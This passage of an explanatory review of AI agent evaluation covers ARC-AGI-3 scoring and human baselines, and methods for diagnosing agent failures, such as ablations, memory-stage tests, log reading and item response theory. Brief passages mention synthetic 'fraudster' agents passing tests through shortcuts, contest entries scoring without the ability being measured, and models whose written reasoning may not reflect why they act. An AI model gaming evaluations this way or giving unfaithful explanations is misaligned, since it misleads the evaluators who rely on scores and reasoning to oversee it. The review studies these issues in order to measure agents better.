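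The *ARC-AGI-3* paper concludes the opposite, that reading the frames is not what limits models. On a variant of another public game, Opus 4.6 scored 0% by itself and 97.1% with a harness from Duke University, though the frames had the same format in both cases. But the harness lets the model run code on past frames, which could help it read a grid as well as reason about one, so the result doesn't rule out perception as a limit.

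Performance also depends on memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of one model's poor play to the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and eventually dropped its oldest moves.

### The human study

ARC Prize tested the games on members of the public at a centre in San Francisco. The technical paper reports 486 participants, 414 candidate games and 2,893 attempts. ARC Prize's April 2026 post *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports 458 participants.

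Each session lasted 90 minutes. Participants received $115 to $140 for attending, plus $5 for every game they finished. They had one attempt of up to 30 minutes at each game, and no one explained the rules. The median attempt took 7.4 minutes. The researchers excluded sessions in which people rushed through the games with little effort.

Ten people tried each candidate game. The foundation considered the game for the benchmark only if at least two of them, working independently, completed every level. Otherwise, the game went back to its designer for changes. The final benchmark has 135 games, of which 25 are public and the rest are private.

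Requiring at least two of ten people to finish a game is a low bar. A game that only one person in five can finish has about a 62% chance of passing, and one that only one person in ten can finish has a 26% chance. When ARC Prize describes the benchmark as 100% solvable by humans, it means that some untrained people can solve each game. The rule establishes this, but doesn't show that a typical person can solve them.

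ARC Prize lists 342 plays of the public games, and 145 of them, or 42%, reached the end. All ten players who tried a game called r11l finished it, but only two of the 14 who tried bp35 did.

### From actions to a score

The official score is called Relative Human Action Efficiency, or RHAE. For each level the agent completes, ARC Prize divides a human baseline number of actions by the agent's number and squares the result:

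level score = (human actions ÷ agent actions)², with a maximum of 1.15.

A level the agent doesn't complete scores zero. A game's score is the average of its level scores, weighted by level number, so level 2 counts twice as much as level 1. This score can't exceed the completed levels' share of the total weight. The benchmark score is the average of all game scores.

Suppose a game has five levels, each with a human baseline of 10 actions. An agent finishes the first four in 10, 20, 10 and 40 actions and never finishes the fifth.

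| Level | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight | Score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 10 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 40 | 0.0625 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 5 | not completed | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Total | | | 15 | 4.75 |

The agent scores 4.75 ÷ 15, or about 32%. The four levels it completed carry 10 of the 15 units of weight, so it could have scored at most 67%. It scored well below that because it played two of the levels inefficiently.

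The formula uses squaring to lower the credit for slow play. Without it, the agent in the example would score 40%, and an agent that took twice as many actions as the baseline would receive half the credit for a level, which ARC Prize considers too generous. The weights reduce the value of early levels, which an agent might pass by luck. Opus 4.7's mistaken win in ka59 could earn at most 1/28 of the game's score, because the game has seven levels and their weights add up to 28.

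Scoring each level separately keeps long levels from dominating a game's score. In the game vc33, people take about 50 actions on the sixth level and fewer than five on the first. If ARC Prize counted actions over the whole game, using 10% more actions on the sixth level would add as many actions as the entire first level takes.

Only moves in the game count as actions. An agent can reason for any length of time, run programs, or simulate any number of moves internally without affecting its score. Restarting a level counts as one action, and the moves from the abandoned attempt still count.

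To save money, ARC Prize stops an agent that has used five times the human baseline on a level. The technical paper calls the effect on scores negligible, since an agent slower than that would earn less than 4% of the credit for the level. But the stopped agent also cannot play the later levels. In a five-level game like the one above, an agent that needed 60 actions for level 1 and 10 for each of the others would score about 94% without the cut-off and zero with it. Few agents may play this way, but an agent that learns can start slowly and then play efficiently.

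### The revision of April 2026

ARC Prize changed the scoring formula twice within about five weeks, according to the change log in its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Quickstart*. It introduced squaring and level weights on 9 March 2026, about two weeks before the launch, and changed the baseline and the maximum level score on 14 April.

At launch, the baseline was the action count of the second-best of ten first-time players, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) announced the move to the median. ARC Prize now uses the "upper median", ranking everyone who completed a level by number of actions and taking the middle count, or the higher of the middle two if the number of people is even. If five people finish a level in 8, 10, 14, 30 and 50 actions, the old baseline is 10 and the new one is 14. An agent that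 takes 20 actions scores 25% under the old rule and 49% under the new one.

ARC Prize made the change to reduce the effect of luck. It had found at least one level where players had to make an early choice without knowing which option was better, and a wrong choice meant they could no longer finish in the fewest possible actions. When the second-best player set the baseline, one unlucky guess could dominate an agent's score for that level, however well it played afterwards.

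The revision does not change the baseline for levels that only two or three people completed, because the upper median of two or three players is the second-best. In five of the 25 public games, this includes the final level, which has the greatest weight.

ARC Prize also raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%. Under the old maximum, a player who fell short of the baseline on one level would score less than 100% for the game, even after easily beating it on every other level. With the higher maximum, high scores on some levels can make up for low scores on others.

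The technical paper gives two values for this maximum. Its text puts the maximum level score at 115%, but its formula limits the ratio of human to agent actions to 1.15 and then squares it, which would allow 132%. The current rules set the maximum at 115%, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*. *OPINE-World* (2026), a paper about an agent for these games, gives the formula behind the official scorecards, which squares the ratio before applying the limit. An agent therefore reaches the maximum when it uses about 7% fewer actions than the baseline, and using even fewer does not raise its score.

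The change also means that an AI can score 100% without matching or beating the median human on every level of every game. ARC Prize's April post states that a 100% score guarantees this, which was true only under the old maximum. In the five-level game, an agent that completes each of levels 2 to 5 in 9 actions earns 1.15 on each. Those levels alone contribute 16.1 points, more than the 15 needed for 100%, so the agent can spend 50 actions on level 1 and still get a perfect score, provided it completes the level. *Witness* (2026), a puzzle benchmark with the same scoring rule, notes that efficient play on one level can offset inefficient play on another, but never an unsolved level.

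ARC Prize estimates that the revision raised scores by about half a percentage point. The April version of the technical paper gives these launch scores on private games: 0.50% for Anthropic's Opus 4.6, 0.40% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.20% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 0.10% for xAI's Grok 4.20. Later models have far surpassed all four. *Workspace Optimization* (2026) lists earlier scores for the same models, with Gemini first at 0.37%, GPT-5.4 second at 0.26% and Opus third at 0.25%. GPT-5.4's score fell even though the new rules are more lenient, so something besides the rules must have changed. Differences of a few tenths of a percentage point are too small to rank these models.

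### How would ordinary people score?

ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) summed up the results as "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." The human figure is the share of games that at least two people finished, whereas the AI figure is an average efficiency score. Most of the human participants would score well below 100% if ARC Prize scored them the way it scores models.

The main reason is that many people don't finish. ARC Prize published every player's results for the five public games with exactly ten plays. If all those players had matched the baseline on every level they completed, their average score would still have been about 67%.

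The scoring of completed levels lowers the average further. About half of the people who finish a level take more actions than the median, and slow players lose more than fast players gain. If three people finish a level in 7, 10 and 15 actions, the baseline is the median, 10, and their scores are 1.15, 1 and 0.44. They average 0.86, even though the baseline comes from their own results.

OpenAI estimates from the published human replays that the average tester scored 48%. It doesn't explain the calculation, and it had an interest in the result because it was arguing that the benchmark understated its own model's ability. But 48% is plausible given how many people failed to finish. *momom2's Shortform*, on a forum, roughly estimates 40% to 80% from the charts in the technical paper.

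momom2 objects that the formula guarantees high human scores and punishes anything below them, and calls the contrast between 100% and less than 1% "basically p-hacking", a term for trying different analyses until one gives the desired result. The criticism of the human figure is fair. A score of 50% sounds like half of human ability, but it is roughly what an average tester would get on the public games. Low scores can be misleading too. Lehmann and colleagues compared agents with 340 of the human replays, ranking each play first by levels completed and then by actions. An agent with an official score of only 5.2% did as well as or better than a fair number of people, with an average rank above about 16% of the replays.

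However, the formula doesn't explain the gap at launch, because squaring affects only the credit for completed levels, and the early models completed very few. Opus 4.7, which came out soon after the launch, finished one of the eight levels of a game called ar25 and scored 0.15%. Without squaring it would have scored about 0.6%, and even perfect efficiency on that level would have earned only 2.8%. The average person was ahead of the models by closer to 48 points than to 100.

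The baseline is also less strict in one respect than momom2 suggests. Participants earned their bonus for finishing games, not for saving moves, and pressing a key takes almost no effort. Some probably experimented when they could have stopped to think. Participants might well have used fewer actions if ARC Prize had paid them to.

### What action efficiency adds

Counting actions penalizes an agent that tries everything, whereas a plain completion rate would give it the same credit as one that works out the rules. In a trial competition in 2025, the two best entries both searched widely through possible actions for a winning combination.

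The action count doesn't separate learning from execution, though. An agent that takes 30 actions on a level with a ten-action solution may have spent 20 on useful experiments, or it may have understood the level at once and then wandered. The foundation has two figures that could help distinguish these cases. For each game, it estimates the fewest actions needed by someone who already knows the rules, and it records the fewest that any first-time player took on each level. The technical paper attributes the difference to exploring and learning, but the official score uses neither figure. *Witness* reports a second score that compares the agent with the shortest solution, although this too combines exploration with execution.

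Action efficiency also counts only actions, though the foundation chose it as a single stand-in for data, time, computing power and risk. Banwait points out that because the formula doesn't count thinking, it favours agents that analyse a great deal before each move. Such an agent may learn from very little experience and still be slow or expensive to run. That trade-off is worthwhile when each action is risky, but not when actions take little effort and are easy to undo.

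Counting actions may add less information about the strongest agents than ARC Prize expected. Before the launch, the foundation predicted that AI systems would keep using many more actions than people even after they became able to finish the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that this holds for brute-force methods but not for the best models, which generally play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game. For those models, the official score mostly reflects whether they complete a level. The cap on level scores hides many of the remaining differences. Lehmann and colleagues recorded two agents that both scored 100 on the public games, although one used 14.5% fewer actions than the other.

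## How can a test show which part of an agent failed?

A low score on ARC-AGI-3, as on most tests of agents, doesn't show which ability the agent lacked. To find the cause, researchers can change one thing about the agent or the task and see whether the score changes. They can also read the log of what the agent did.

### Supplying the missing part

If an agent fails at a task that requires planning, researchers can give it a tool that does the planning and see whether it then succeeds. *CubeBench* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) did this with the Rubik's cube.

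The agent sees the cube in one of four forms: a string of letters representing its 54 stickers, a picture of the cube unfolded flat, a picture of one face, or a picture of one corner and the three faces that meet there. The last two show only part of the cube, so the agent has to change its viewpoint to see the rest. It can write and run programs, and it has 20 turns and 30 minutes. Short tasks take 1 to 4 moves, and long tasks take 8 to 20.

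Without help, GPT-5 solved 75% of the short tasks when given the letter string. None of the models solved any long task in any form, though all were from 2025 or earlier. Gao and colleagues then gave three of the models a solver, a program that works out the moves from a description of the cube. The "standard" solver takes the stickers in a different order from the one the agent sees, so the agent has to rearrange them. The "ideal" solver does the rearranging itself. The table gives success rates on long tasks, each based on 20 cubes.

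| | No solver | Standard solver | Ideal solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, letters | 0% | 95% | 100% |
| GPT-5, unfolded picture | 0% | 70% | 80% |
| GPT-5, single faces | 0% | 95% | 100% |
| GPT-5, corners | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, letters | 0% | 65% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, unfolded picture | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, letters | 0% | 85% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, unfolded picture | 0% | 0% | 0% |

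With the letter string and the ideal solver, all three models went from complete failure to complete success. They could evidently read the string, call the tool and follow its instructions, but they couldn't find the moves on their own.

The experiment doesn't show why the models couldn't find the moves. Gao and colleagues blame an inability to track the cube over many imagined turns. But GPT-5 often wrote a program to search for a solution, and it averaged about 86,000 moves per run on the short tasks. With 12 possible moves per turn, there are about 21,000 sequences of four moves and 430 million sequences of eight. A simple search that solves the short tasks would run out of time on the long ones, however well the model could picture a cube. When GPT-5 had to list its moves without a program to search for them, its success rate on the short tasks fell from 75% to 25%, so even the short-task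 score largely measured programming.

It can also be unclear which ability a tool replaces. Gao and colleagues treat the difference between the two solvers as a sign of spatial reasoning, because the agent has to match stickers across two layouts. An agent could also match them by following a list of positions, or by trial and error, which they saw some agents use.

The partial views raise a similar problem. Gao and colleagues use them to test exploration, but GPT-5 had to look around the cube to solve tasks from single faces, and with the ideal solver it solved every long one. Its failure with corner views must therefore have another cause. Gao and colleagues point out that a program can convert a flat face to text more easily than a corner view, because the face is a neat grid. GPT-5 probably had trouble reading or combining the angled pictures, not deciding where to look.

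### Failures that interact

Changing one thing at a time can mislead when an agent has more than one weakness. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed every long task when it had the unfolded picture and no solver. It still failed them all when only the solver was added or only the picture was replaced with letters, but it solved all 20 cubes with both changes. A researcher who tried each change separately would have concluded that neither vision nor planning was a problem, even though both were.

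The remedy is to test combinations of old and new parts, but the number of combinations doubles with each replaceable part. An agent with three replaceable parts has eight combinations, and an agent with ten has 1,024.

Even with results for every combination of repairs, it isn't obvious how to divide the blame. *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) proposes using Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing credit among contributors. The Shapley value of a repair is its average effect over every order in which the repairs could be made. For Gemini, whichever repair comes first, the letters or the solver, adds nothing, and the second adds 100 percentage points. Each repair therefore has a Shapley value of 50 points. This division is fair, but a developer who made only one repair would gain nothing.

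### Replacing a component

*PRISM* (Lim, Sun and colleagues, 2026) builds an agent from separate modules so that researchers can swap them. The agent does household tasks such as making coffee or getting a living room ready for a party, all in simulated apartments.

At each step, the perception module lists the objects in view. In the main experiments, this list comes directly from the simulator, so it is always correct. The memory module is a language model that has a complete list of what each room contains. It summarises progress and suggests which room to visit next. The planning module, also a language model, then chooses one action, such as opening a drawer. The agent has 60 steps to finish.

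The agent completed 74% of 45 tasks with GPT-5.2 in both the memory and planning modules. Lim and colleagues then changed one component at a time.

| Change | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 74% |
| A vision model lists the objects in view | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 does the planning | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 handles memory | 70% |
| No list of what each room contains | 60% |
| No summary of progress | 38% |
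| Raw list of past actions replaces the summary | 62% |

One task is worth about two percentage points, so using Claude for planning or memory changed the result by only one or two tasks. That is too little to show which model is better at either job.

Without the summary of progress, the planning module kept returning to things the agent had already done. Removing the summary lowered the score by 36 points, and a raw list of past actions restored 24 of them. These results suggest that the summary helps mostly because it retains the history, with compression accounting for the other 12 points. Lim and colleagues conclude instead that it helps because it compresses the history, not because it retains it, since the raw list did worse than the summary.

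Removing a component shows that the agent depends on it, but not why the complete agent fails. The complete agent, which used summaries, failed 26% of the tasks. Some of the summaries may have been wrong, but removing them can't show how often. Researchers would need to replace them with better ones, such as summaries written by a person, and see how many of the failures disappear.

The perception experiment does allow this comparison. Replacing the vision model with the simulator's perfect list raises the score from 62% to 74%, so errors in recognising objects lower it by about 12 points. The true loss may be larger, because the software made the vision model's task easier. When the model named a type of object, the software treated every visible object of that type as found.

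Replacing one module also changes what the others do. When the vision model missed an important object, such as a refrigerator, the memory module suggested the wrong rooms. The average number of steps rose from 27 to 34, and the amount of text the agent processed nearly doubled. Lim and colleagues attribute the extra text to longer reasoning by the planning module, although some of it may be the vision model's own output. The 12-point loss therefore measures the effect of poor vision on this combination of memory and planning, and it might be smaller with a planning module that checked each room twice.

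PRISM also sorts its full set of 300 tasks into three groups: explicit instructions, vague requests such as "I'm tired", and long tasks with at least three objects. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite completed 70% of the vague requests but only 20% of the long tasks, while GPT-5.2 completed 72% and 80%. The smaller model therefore struggles with long tasks, but these require both memory and planning, so the scores don't show which one failed. Lim and colleagues suggest that the model's context window fills up and pushes out later instructions. But they designed the agent to keep only its last ten actions to prevent its prompts from growing this way, so their explanation needs to be tested separately.

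### Storing, finding and using information

An agent with an external memory has to store the right information, find it later and use it correctly. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* that a storage error has no visible effect until the agent reads the memory, so outward behaviour doesn't reveal which stage failed. One response is to write separate tasks for each stage, as Garg, Song and Kolhe (2026) did in *MemFail* for summarising, storing and retrieving.

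*AMA-Bench* (Zhao, Yuan et al., 2026) instead supplies the missing information at different stages. Its main part has 2,496 questions about logs of agents working in areas such as web browsing, software engineering and games. GPT-5.2 answered 72% correctly when it read the logs directly. It scored 80% on questions about what caused or allowed an event, but only 60% on those that required condensing a log to its key facts. These scores are grouped by type of question, so they don't show whether an error arose in storage, retrieval or use.

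To separate the stages, Zhao and colleagues used a simulated world in which software can identify exactly which steps of a log contain the answer. They asked the same kind of question under three conditions, giving the model the original text of those steps, the memory system's stored version of them, or whatever the memory system found by itself.

| Memory system | Original text | Stored version | System's own search |
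|---|---|---|---|
| HippoRAG2 | 46% | 37% | 21% |
| Mem1 | 46% | 29% | 20% |
| A-Mem | 46% | 29% | 24% |
| MemoryBank | 46% | 27% | 26% |

MemoryBank loses 19 points in storage and one in retrieval, whereas HippoRAG2 loses 9 in storage and 16 in retrieval. Their final scores are only five points apart, but they need different repairs. The experiment therefore separates failures in storing, retrieving and using information. However, the retrieval loss may include some failures in use, because a search can also return irrelevant text that distracts the model.

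Even when given the right evidence directly, without the memory system, the model answered 54% of the questions incorrectly. On these questions, failures to use the evidence caused more errors than storage and retrieval failures combined. Zhao and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the main bottleneck is the design of memory systems, not the ability of the model. Their evidence that the model matters less comes from comparing two fairly small versions of Qwen3, and a much stronger model might make a larger difference.

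Yuan, Su and Yao (2026), in *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory*, found far fewer failures of use. They asked questions about long conversations and combined three ways of storing information with three ways of searching it, using GPT-5 mini throughout. The model had relevant information but answered wrongly on only 4% to 8% of questions, while retrieval failed on 11% to 46%. Conversations may be easier to use than the machine-generated logs in AMA-Bench. Yuan and colleagues also count a case as a retrieval failure if the system never stored enough detail to answer the question, so their study separates failures of use from earlier failures but doesn't distinguish between storage and retrieval.

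AMA-Bench asks its questions after the agent has finished its work, whereas a working agent must also decide when to consult its memory and what to look for. To check whether this difference matters, Zhao and colleagues tested the same agent with each of six memory systems on text adventures and database tasks. Success at these tasks correlated with accuracy on the matching questions at 0.96 and 0.98. Six is a small sample, but the correlations suggest that the questions measure something a working agent needs.

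### The same problem in text and pictures

Researchers can also keep the problem the same and change how they present it. A model that solves a puzzle in text but not as a picture can probably do the reasoning, as with the search game in NeuroCognition. SPACE, an earlier benchmark from Apple, applied this method to a wide range of spatial tests. *Does Spatial Cognition Emerge in Frontier Models?* (Ramakrishnan, Wijmans and colleagues, 2024) used SPACE to test models that newer ones have long since replaced.

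Nine of the benchmark's ten small-scale tests exist both as pictures and as grids of characters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 44% on the picture tests and 65% on the text tests, and GPT-4o averaged 40% and 65%.

The two versions are not always equally hard. In mental rotation, for example, the model has to recognise a three-dimensional shape from another angle in the picture version, while the text version uses flat patterns. Ramakrishnan and colleagues identify three tests with much easier text versions. Excluding those three and the test that has no text version, Claude still averages 49% for pictures and 71% for text, so the easier tests don't explain the gap.

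Human scores provide another check. In the perspective-taking test, the test-taker imagines standing beside one object and facing a second, then gives the direction of a third. People scored 80% with pictures and 75% with text, so the two versions were about equally hard for them. Claude scored 50% with text but only 22% with pictures, no better than guessing among the four answers.

The gap between formats could mean that the model misread the picture, or that it read the picture correctly but couldn't reason about it. To find out, Ramakrishnan and colleagues asked simple questions about the same pictures, such as which objects were present and whether one was to the left of another. For the perspective-taking pictures, GPT-4o answered 92% of these questions correctly but scored only 27% on the test itself. They conclude that models understood the pictures and lacked spatial ability. The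 evidence for this is fairly good on the perspective-taking test, although working out a direction may require more precise vision than telling left from right.

The conclusion is less convincing for the larger navigation tasks, in which the model watches a walk through a building and then answers questions about the layout. When GPT-4o was shown pairs of consecutive frames and asked whether the camera had moved forward, turned left, turned right or stayed still, it was right only 59% of the time. A model that misjudges movement that often can't build an accurate map, even if its spatial reasoning is perfect.

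Failure in both formats is also hard to interpret. Claude completed 2% of mazes when given pictures and 10% when given text. It may have been unable to plan a route, or it may have had trouble reading both the pictures and the grids of characters.

### Reading the record of play

By reading an agent's log, researchers can find possible causes of failure that nobody thought to test. In May 2026, ARC Prize reported three recurring errors from its analysis of 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7.

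The most common failure was noticing what an action does without working out how the game works. In the painting game cd82, Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth step that one key turned the container, and by its sixth that another poured the paint. It never combined these facts to copy the target pattern, and it scored zero.

Models also mistook new games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5 interpreted the maze game ls20 as Breakout, an arcade game in which the player uses a paddle to bounce a ball against bricks, and wasted actions as a result.

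The third error was to complete a level without learning the right lesson from it, as Opus did in ka59 when it misunderstood what a click does. In another game, ar25, Opus understood on the first level that objects moved as mirror images. On the second level, it discovered at step 227 that it could also move the mirror line, but then drifted towards rules it had made up, such as punching holes.

These examples are more informative than the models' scores of 0.43% and 0.18%, but they don't show what caused the failures. ARC Prize doesn't report how often each error occurred, or whether the models made the same errors on levels they completed. If a model often compares new games to Breakout and still wins some of them, the comparison may do little harm. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* quotes GPT-5.5 writing that ls20 "could be more like 'Breakout'",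 which sounds more like a guess than a firm belief.

It is also hard to tell where a failure began. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) points out that one early decision can ruin a run of hundreds of steps, and that human judgements about which step was decisive are often ambiguous.

AI systems make many mistakes when they read logs to find where an agent failed. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, tested them on 311 runs of a household text game, each with 30 steps and one planted error. GPT-4.1 found the faulty step in 59% of the runs. When they removed the agent's written reasoning and left only its actions and observations, the figure fell to 15%.

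A high score on this test would not have proved much either, because the planted errors had recognisable wording. A simple classifier that looked at the words of one step at a time found the error in every run. It never compared a step with earlier ones, so it could not have detected, for example, that the agent claimed to have a book it had not yet found. Such mistakes are less likely in ARC Prize's analysis, because people checked what the coding agents found, but ARC Prize doesn't say how many findings they rejected.

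Relying on written reasoning is risky because a model can write a plausible explanation and still choose its action for other reasons. GPT-5.5's scored runs didn't include any reasoning, so ARC Prize had to run the model again in an "analysis mode" that prompted it to describe its thinking more explicitly. Asking for explanations may have changed how it played.

An agent's later actions can support an explanation of its failure. On the second level of ka59, Opus wrote that it should click each target to fill it, and it kept clicking them even though this didn't work. Because its behaviour matched its stated theory, the statement is better evidence than a remark that had no effect on play.

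Some of the errors may also have come from the harness. OpenAI found that a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was confused largely because it lost its earlier reasoning and moves. OpenAI didn't repeat the experiment with Opus 4.7, but Opus had played in the same harness. A model that can't reread its earlier reasoning might well fail to connect two discoveries in cd82, or abandon a correct idea in ar25. Both would look like poor reasoning in the log. Rerunning the same games with the reasoning retained would show which errors remain.

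## How can a capability be inferred from results on many tasks?

Researchers can infer an agent's capabilities by giving it many tasks with different demands and examining the pattern of successes and failures. They can do this even when they can't take the agent apart or rerun it with a different component. If an agent fails mainly when it has to remember something, weak memory is the likely cause. Statistical models make this reasoning precise and estimate how uncertain the conclusion is.

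### Ability and difficulty on one scale

Item response theory is a family of statistical models that estimate a test-taker's ability and each task's difficulty together. In the common two-parameter version, the probability of success is

P = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*a*(*θ* − *b*)</sup>).

Here *θ* is the test-taker's ability and *b* is the task's difficulty, both on the same scale. When they are equal, the chance of success is 50%. The discrimination, *a*, sets how sharply the chance rises as ability passes difficulty. The formula describes an S-shaped curve called a logistic function.

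An agent with ability 2 has a 73% chance of solving a task with difficulty 1 and discrimination 1, because 1 / (1 + e<sup>−1</sup>) = 0.73. An agent with ability 0 has a 27% chance. If the task's discrimination were 2, the chances would be 88% and 12%, so the task would separate the two agents better.

Researchers start with only a table of successes and failures. A program then searches for the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that best explain the table. *CWE-bench* (2026), a benchmark of defensive computer security, uses a simpler version called the Rasch model, which gives every task the same discrimination. Each of its 11 agents attempted the same 250 tasks four times, so ranking them by ability gives the same order as ranking them by success rate.

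The Rasch model also compares agents with tasks. The estimated difficulty of 66 of the tasks is above the strongest agent's ability, so even that agent would probably fail them more often than it succeeded. The uncertainty ranges of the top four agents (Claude Opus 5.5, Muse Wonder, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra) overlap, so the results don't clearly rank them.

A shared scale is more useful when agents take different tasks. In *Model or Scaffold?*, Bulut (2026) analysed 166 public entries on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems from real software projects. Using the recorded results, Bulut simulated a short test that chose each task to be as close as possible in difficulty to the current estimate of the agent's ability. After 25 tasks, the predicted success rate on all 500 had an average error of 3.2 percentage points, compared with 7.0 when the plain success rate on 25 random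 tasks was used as the prediction.

A single ability score can rank agents but can't explain why they fail, because two tasks can be equally difficult for different reasons. One score might still capture most of the differences between language models. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) proposes that language models share one dominant ability because they all learn mainly by predicting internet text. This would fit Hou and colleagues' finding that a model's general level predicted its test scores far better than the psychologists' categories did.

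### Tasks with several demands

Item response theory can include several abilities. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) sets out the standard extension, which multiplies each ability by a weight, adds the results, subtracts the difficulty and then applies the logistic function. Adding makes the abilities compensatory, so enough of one makes up for a lack of another. That seems wrong for fetching a hidden ball, since an agent that can't steer will fail however good its memory is. Giving each ability its own term and multiplying the terms fits this case better, because the product is low whenever any term is low.

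Suppose a task requires memory and navigation, and the chance of success is

P = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(memory − memory demand)</sup>) × 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(navigation − navigation demand)</sup>).

Agent A has a memory ability of 3 and a navigation ability of 1, and agent B has a memory ability of 1 and a navigation ability of 3. Each task has a memory demand and a navigation demand, and each demand can be 0 or 2, which gives four tasks. On the task with a memory demand of 2 and a navigation demand of 0, both of A's abilities exceed the demand by 1. Each term is therefore 0.73, and A's chance of success is 0.73 × 0.73, or 53%. B's memory falls short by 1, which gives a term of 0.27, and its navigation exceeds the demand by 3, which gives 0.95. Its chance is 0.27 × 0.95, or 26%.

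| Memory demand | Navigation demand | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 0 | 53% | 26% |
| 0 | 2 | 26% | 53% |
| 2 | 2 | 20% | 20% |
| Average | | 42% | 42% |

The two agents have the same average but tend to fail on different tasks. Adding each agent's abilities into one total would also hide this difference, since both totals are 4.

A benchmark made only of tasks with equal demands would never distinguish A from B, however many times they attempted them. The other two tasks do distinguish them, but only over more than a handful of attempts. In ten attempts at the memory task, A would succeed about five times and B about three, a gap that chance alone could easily produce.

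### Bayesian triangulation

Burden and colleagues developed a method, Bayesian triangulation, for working backwards from such results to an agent's abilities. It has four steps:

1. Researchers annotate each task with its demands, such as the distance to a reward.
2. They specify how abilities meet those demands, for example with the product above. The resulting model is called a measurement layout.
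3. A program estimates the agent's abilities. It starts with a wide range of possible values and gives more weight to those that make the agent's actual results more probable.
4. Researchers use the estimates to predict the agent's success on new tasks from their demands.

Agents A and B can illustrate the third step. Suppose an unknown agent is equally likely to be either, and it succeeds at the memory task and fails at the navigation task. The probability of these results is 0.534 × 0.744 = 0.397 for A and 0.256 × 0.466 = 0.119 for B, so the probability that the agent is A is 0.397 ÷ (0.397 + 0.119), or 77%. If it produced the same results three times in a row, the probability would be 97%. In practice the program compares a range of possible abilities, not just two.

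Item response theory estimates each task's difficulty from the results of all the systems tested, so estimates can shift when new systems take the test. In triangulation, the demands come from the annotations, so researchers can profile an agent from its own results alone, but they have to know in advance which demands matter.

Burden and colleagues first applied the method to the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition in which agents had to find rewards in a simulated arena. They analysed how 68 entrants did on 69 simple tasks. The layout multiplied a vision term, based on the reward's size, by a navigation term, based on its distance. A reward behind the agent counted as 50% farther away. It also estimated each agent's preference for left or right, and a noise level for results that the other features didn't explain.

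Two entrants, Juohmaru and AirbrainNM, may be a real case of agents A and B. Each succeeded at 54% of the tasks, but Juohmaru had the higher navigation estimate (2.5 against 1.5, on a scale up to 5.3) and AirbrainNM had the higher vision estimate (1.3 against 0.9, on a scale up to 1.9). The standard deviations are 1.1 and 0.7 for navigation and about 0.4 for both vision estimates, so 69 tasks were too few to tell whether the two agents differ in either capability.

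Burden and colleagues repeatedly set aside a fifth of the tasks, estimated each agent's abilities from the rest, and used these profiles to predict the missing results. For agents with success rates between 20% and 70%, the predictions were better than ones based on the average success rate. Agents outside that range succeeded or failed so consistently that there was less variation in their results to explain.

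Nobody knows the true abilities of the competition's entrants, so the researchers also tested the method on 30 synthetic agents, using tasks from O-PIAAGETS, a battery of object-permanence tests. One team specified each agent's abilities and simulated its results. A second team, which didn't know the abilities, built a layout and tried to recover them. Its layout included object permanence, memory, vision and four kinds of navigation, such as crossing ramps and avoiding lava.

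The second team described about 75% of the agents correctly. It did especially well with agents that had object permanence but failed because of one other weakness. But it missed the "fraudsters", which relied on shortcuts such as heading for the reward's last visible location. The layout had no term for shortcuts, so their successes counted as evidence of object permanence.

The typical error (the root mean square) for object permanence was large, at 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1. Always guessing 0.5 would give an error of 0.29 if the true values were spread evenly over the scale, although the synthetic agents' abilities may have been more extreme. The error was only 0.13 for the 13 agents whose behaviour depended solely on features in the layout. One of the other agents could find rewards hidden under cups but rarely anywhere else. Because the layout did not include the type of task, this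 agent's failures counted as evidence against object permanence in general.

A profile can also suggest that an agent scored well without the ability a test was meant to measure. *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used measurement layouts to study entries to a contest in Melting Pot, a collection of simulated social situations meant to test cooperation. The top entries tended to do well in situations that required no cooperative ability, and some lower-scoring entries were estimated to have more of that ability. The contest's organisers reported that the winner used hand-written rules tailored to particular environments.

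The method had less success with language-model agents in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025), which studied situations where the agents' interests partly conflict. Measurement layouts predicted scores about as well as linear regression and worse than XGBoost, a general machine-learning method that doesn't estimate abilities. For some agents, every method did worse than a baseline prediction. The paper sensibly shows profiles only for agents whose scores the layout predicted reasonably well, since a profile that can't predict an agent's results is a poor explanation of them.

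### Rating any task on the same scales

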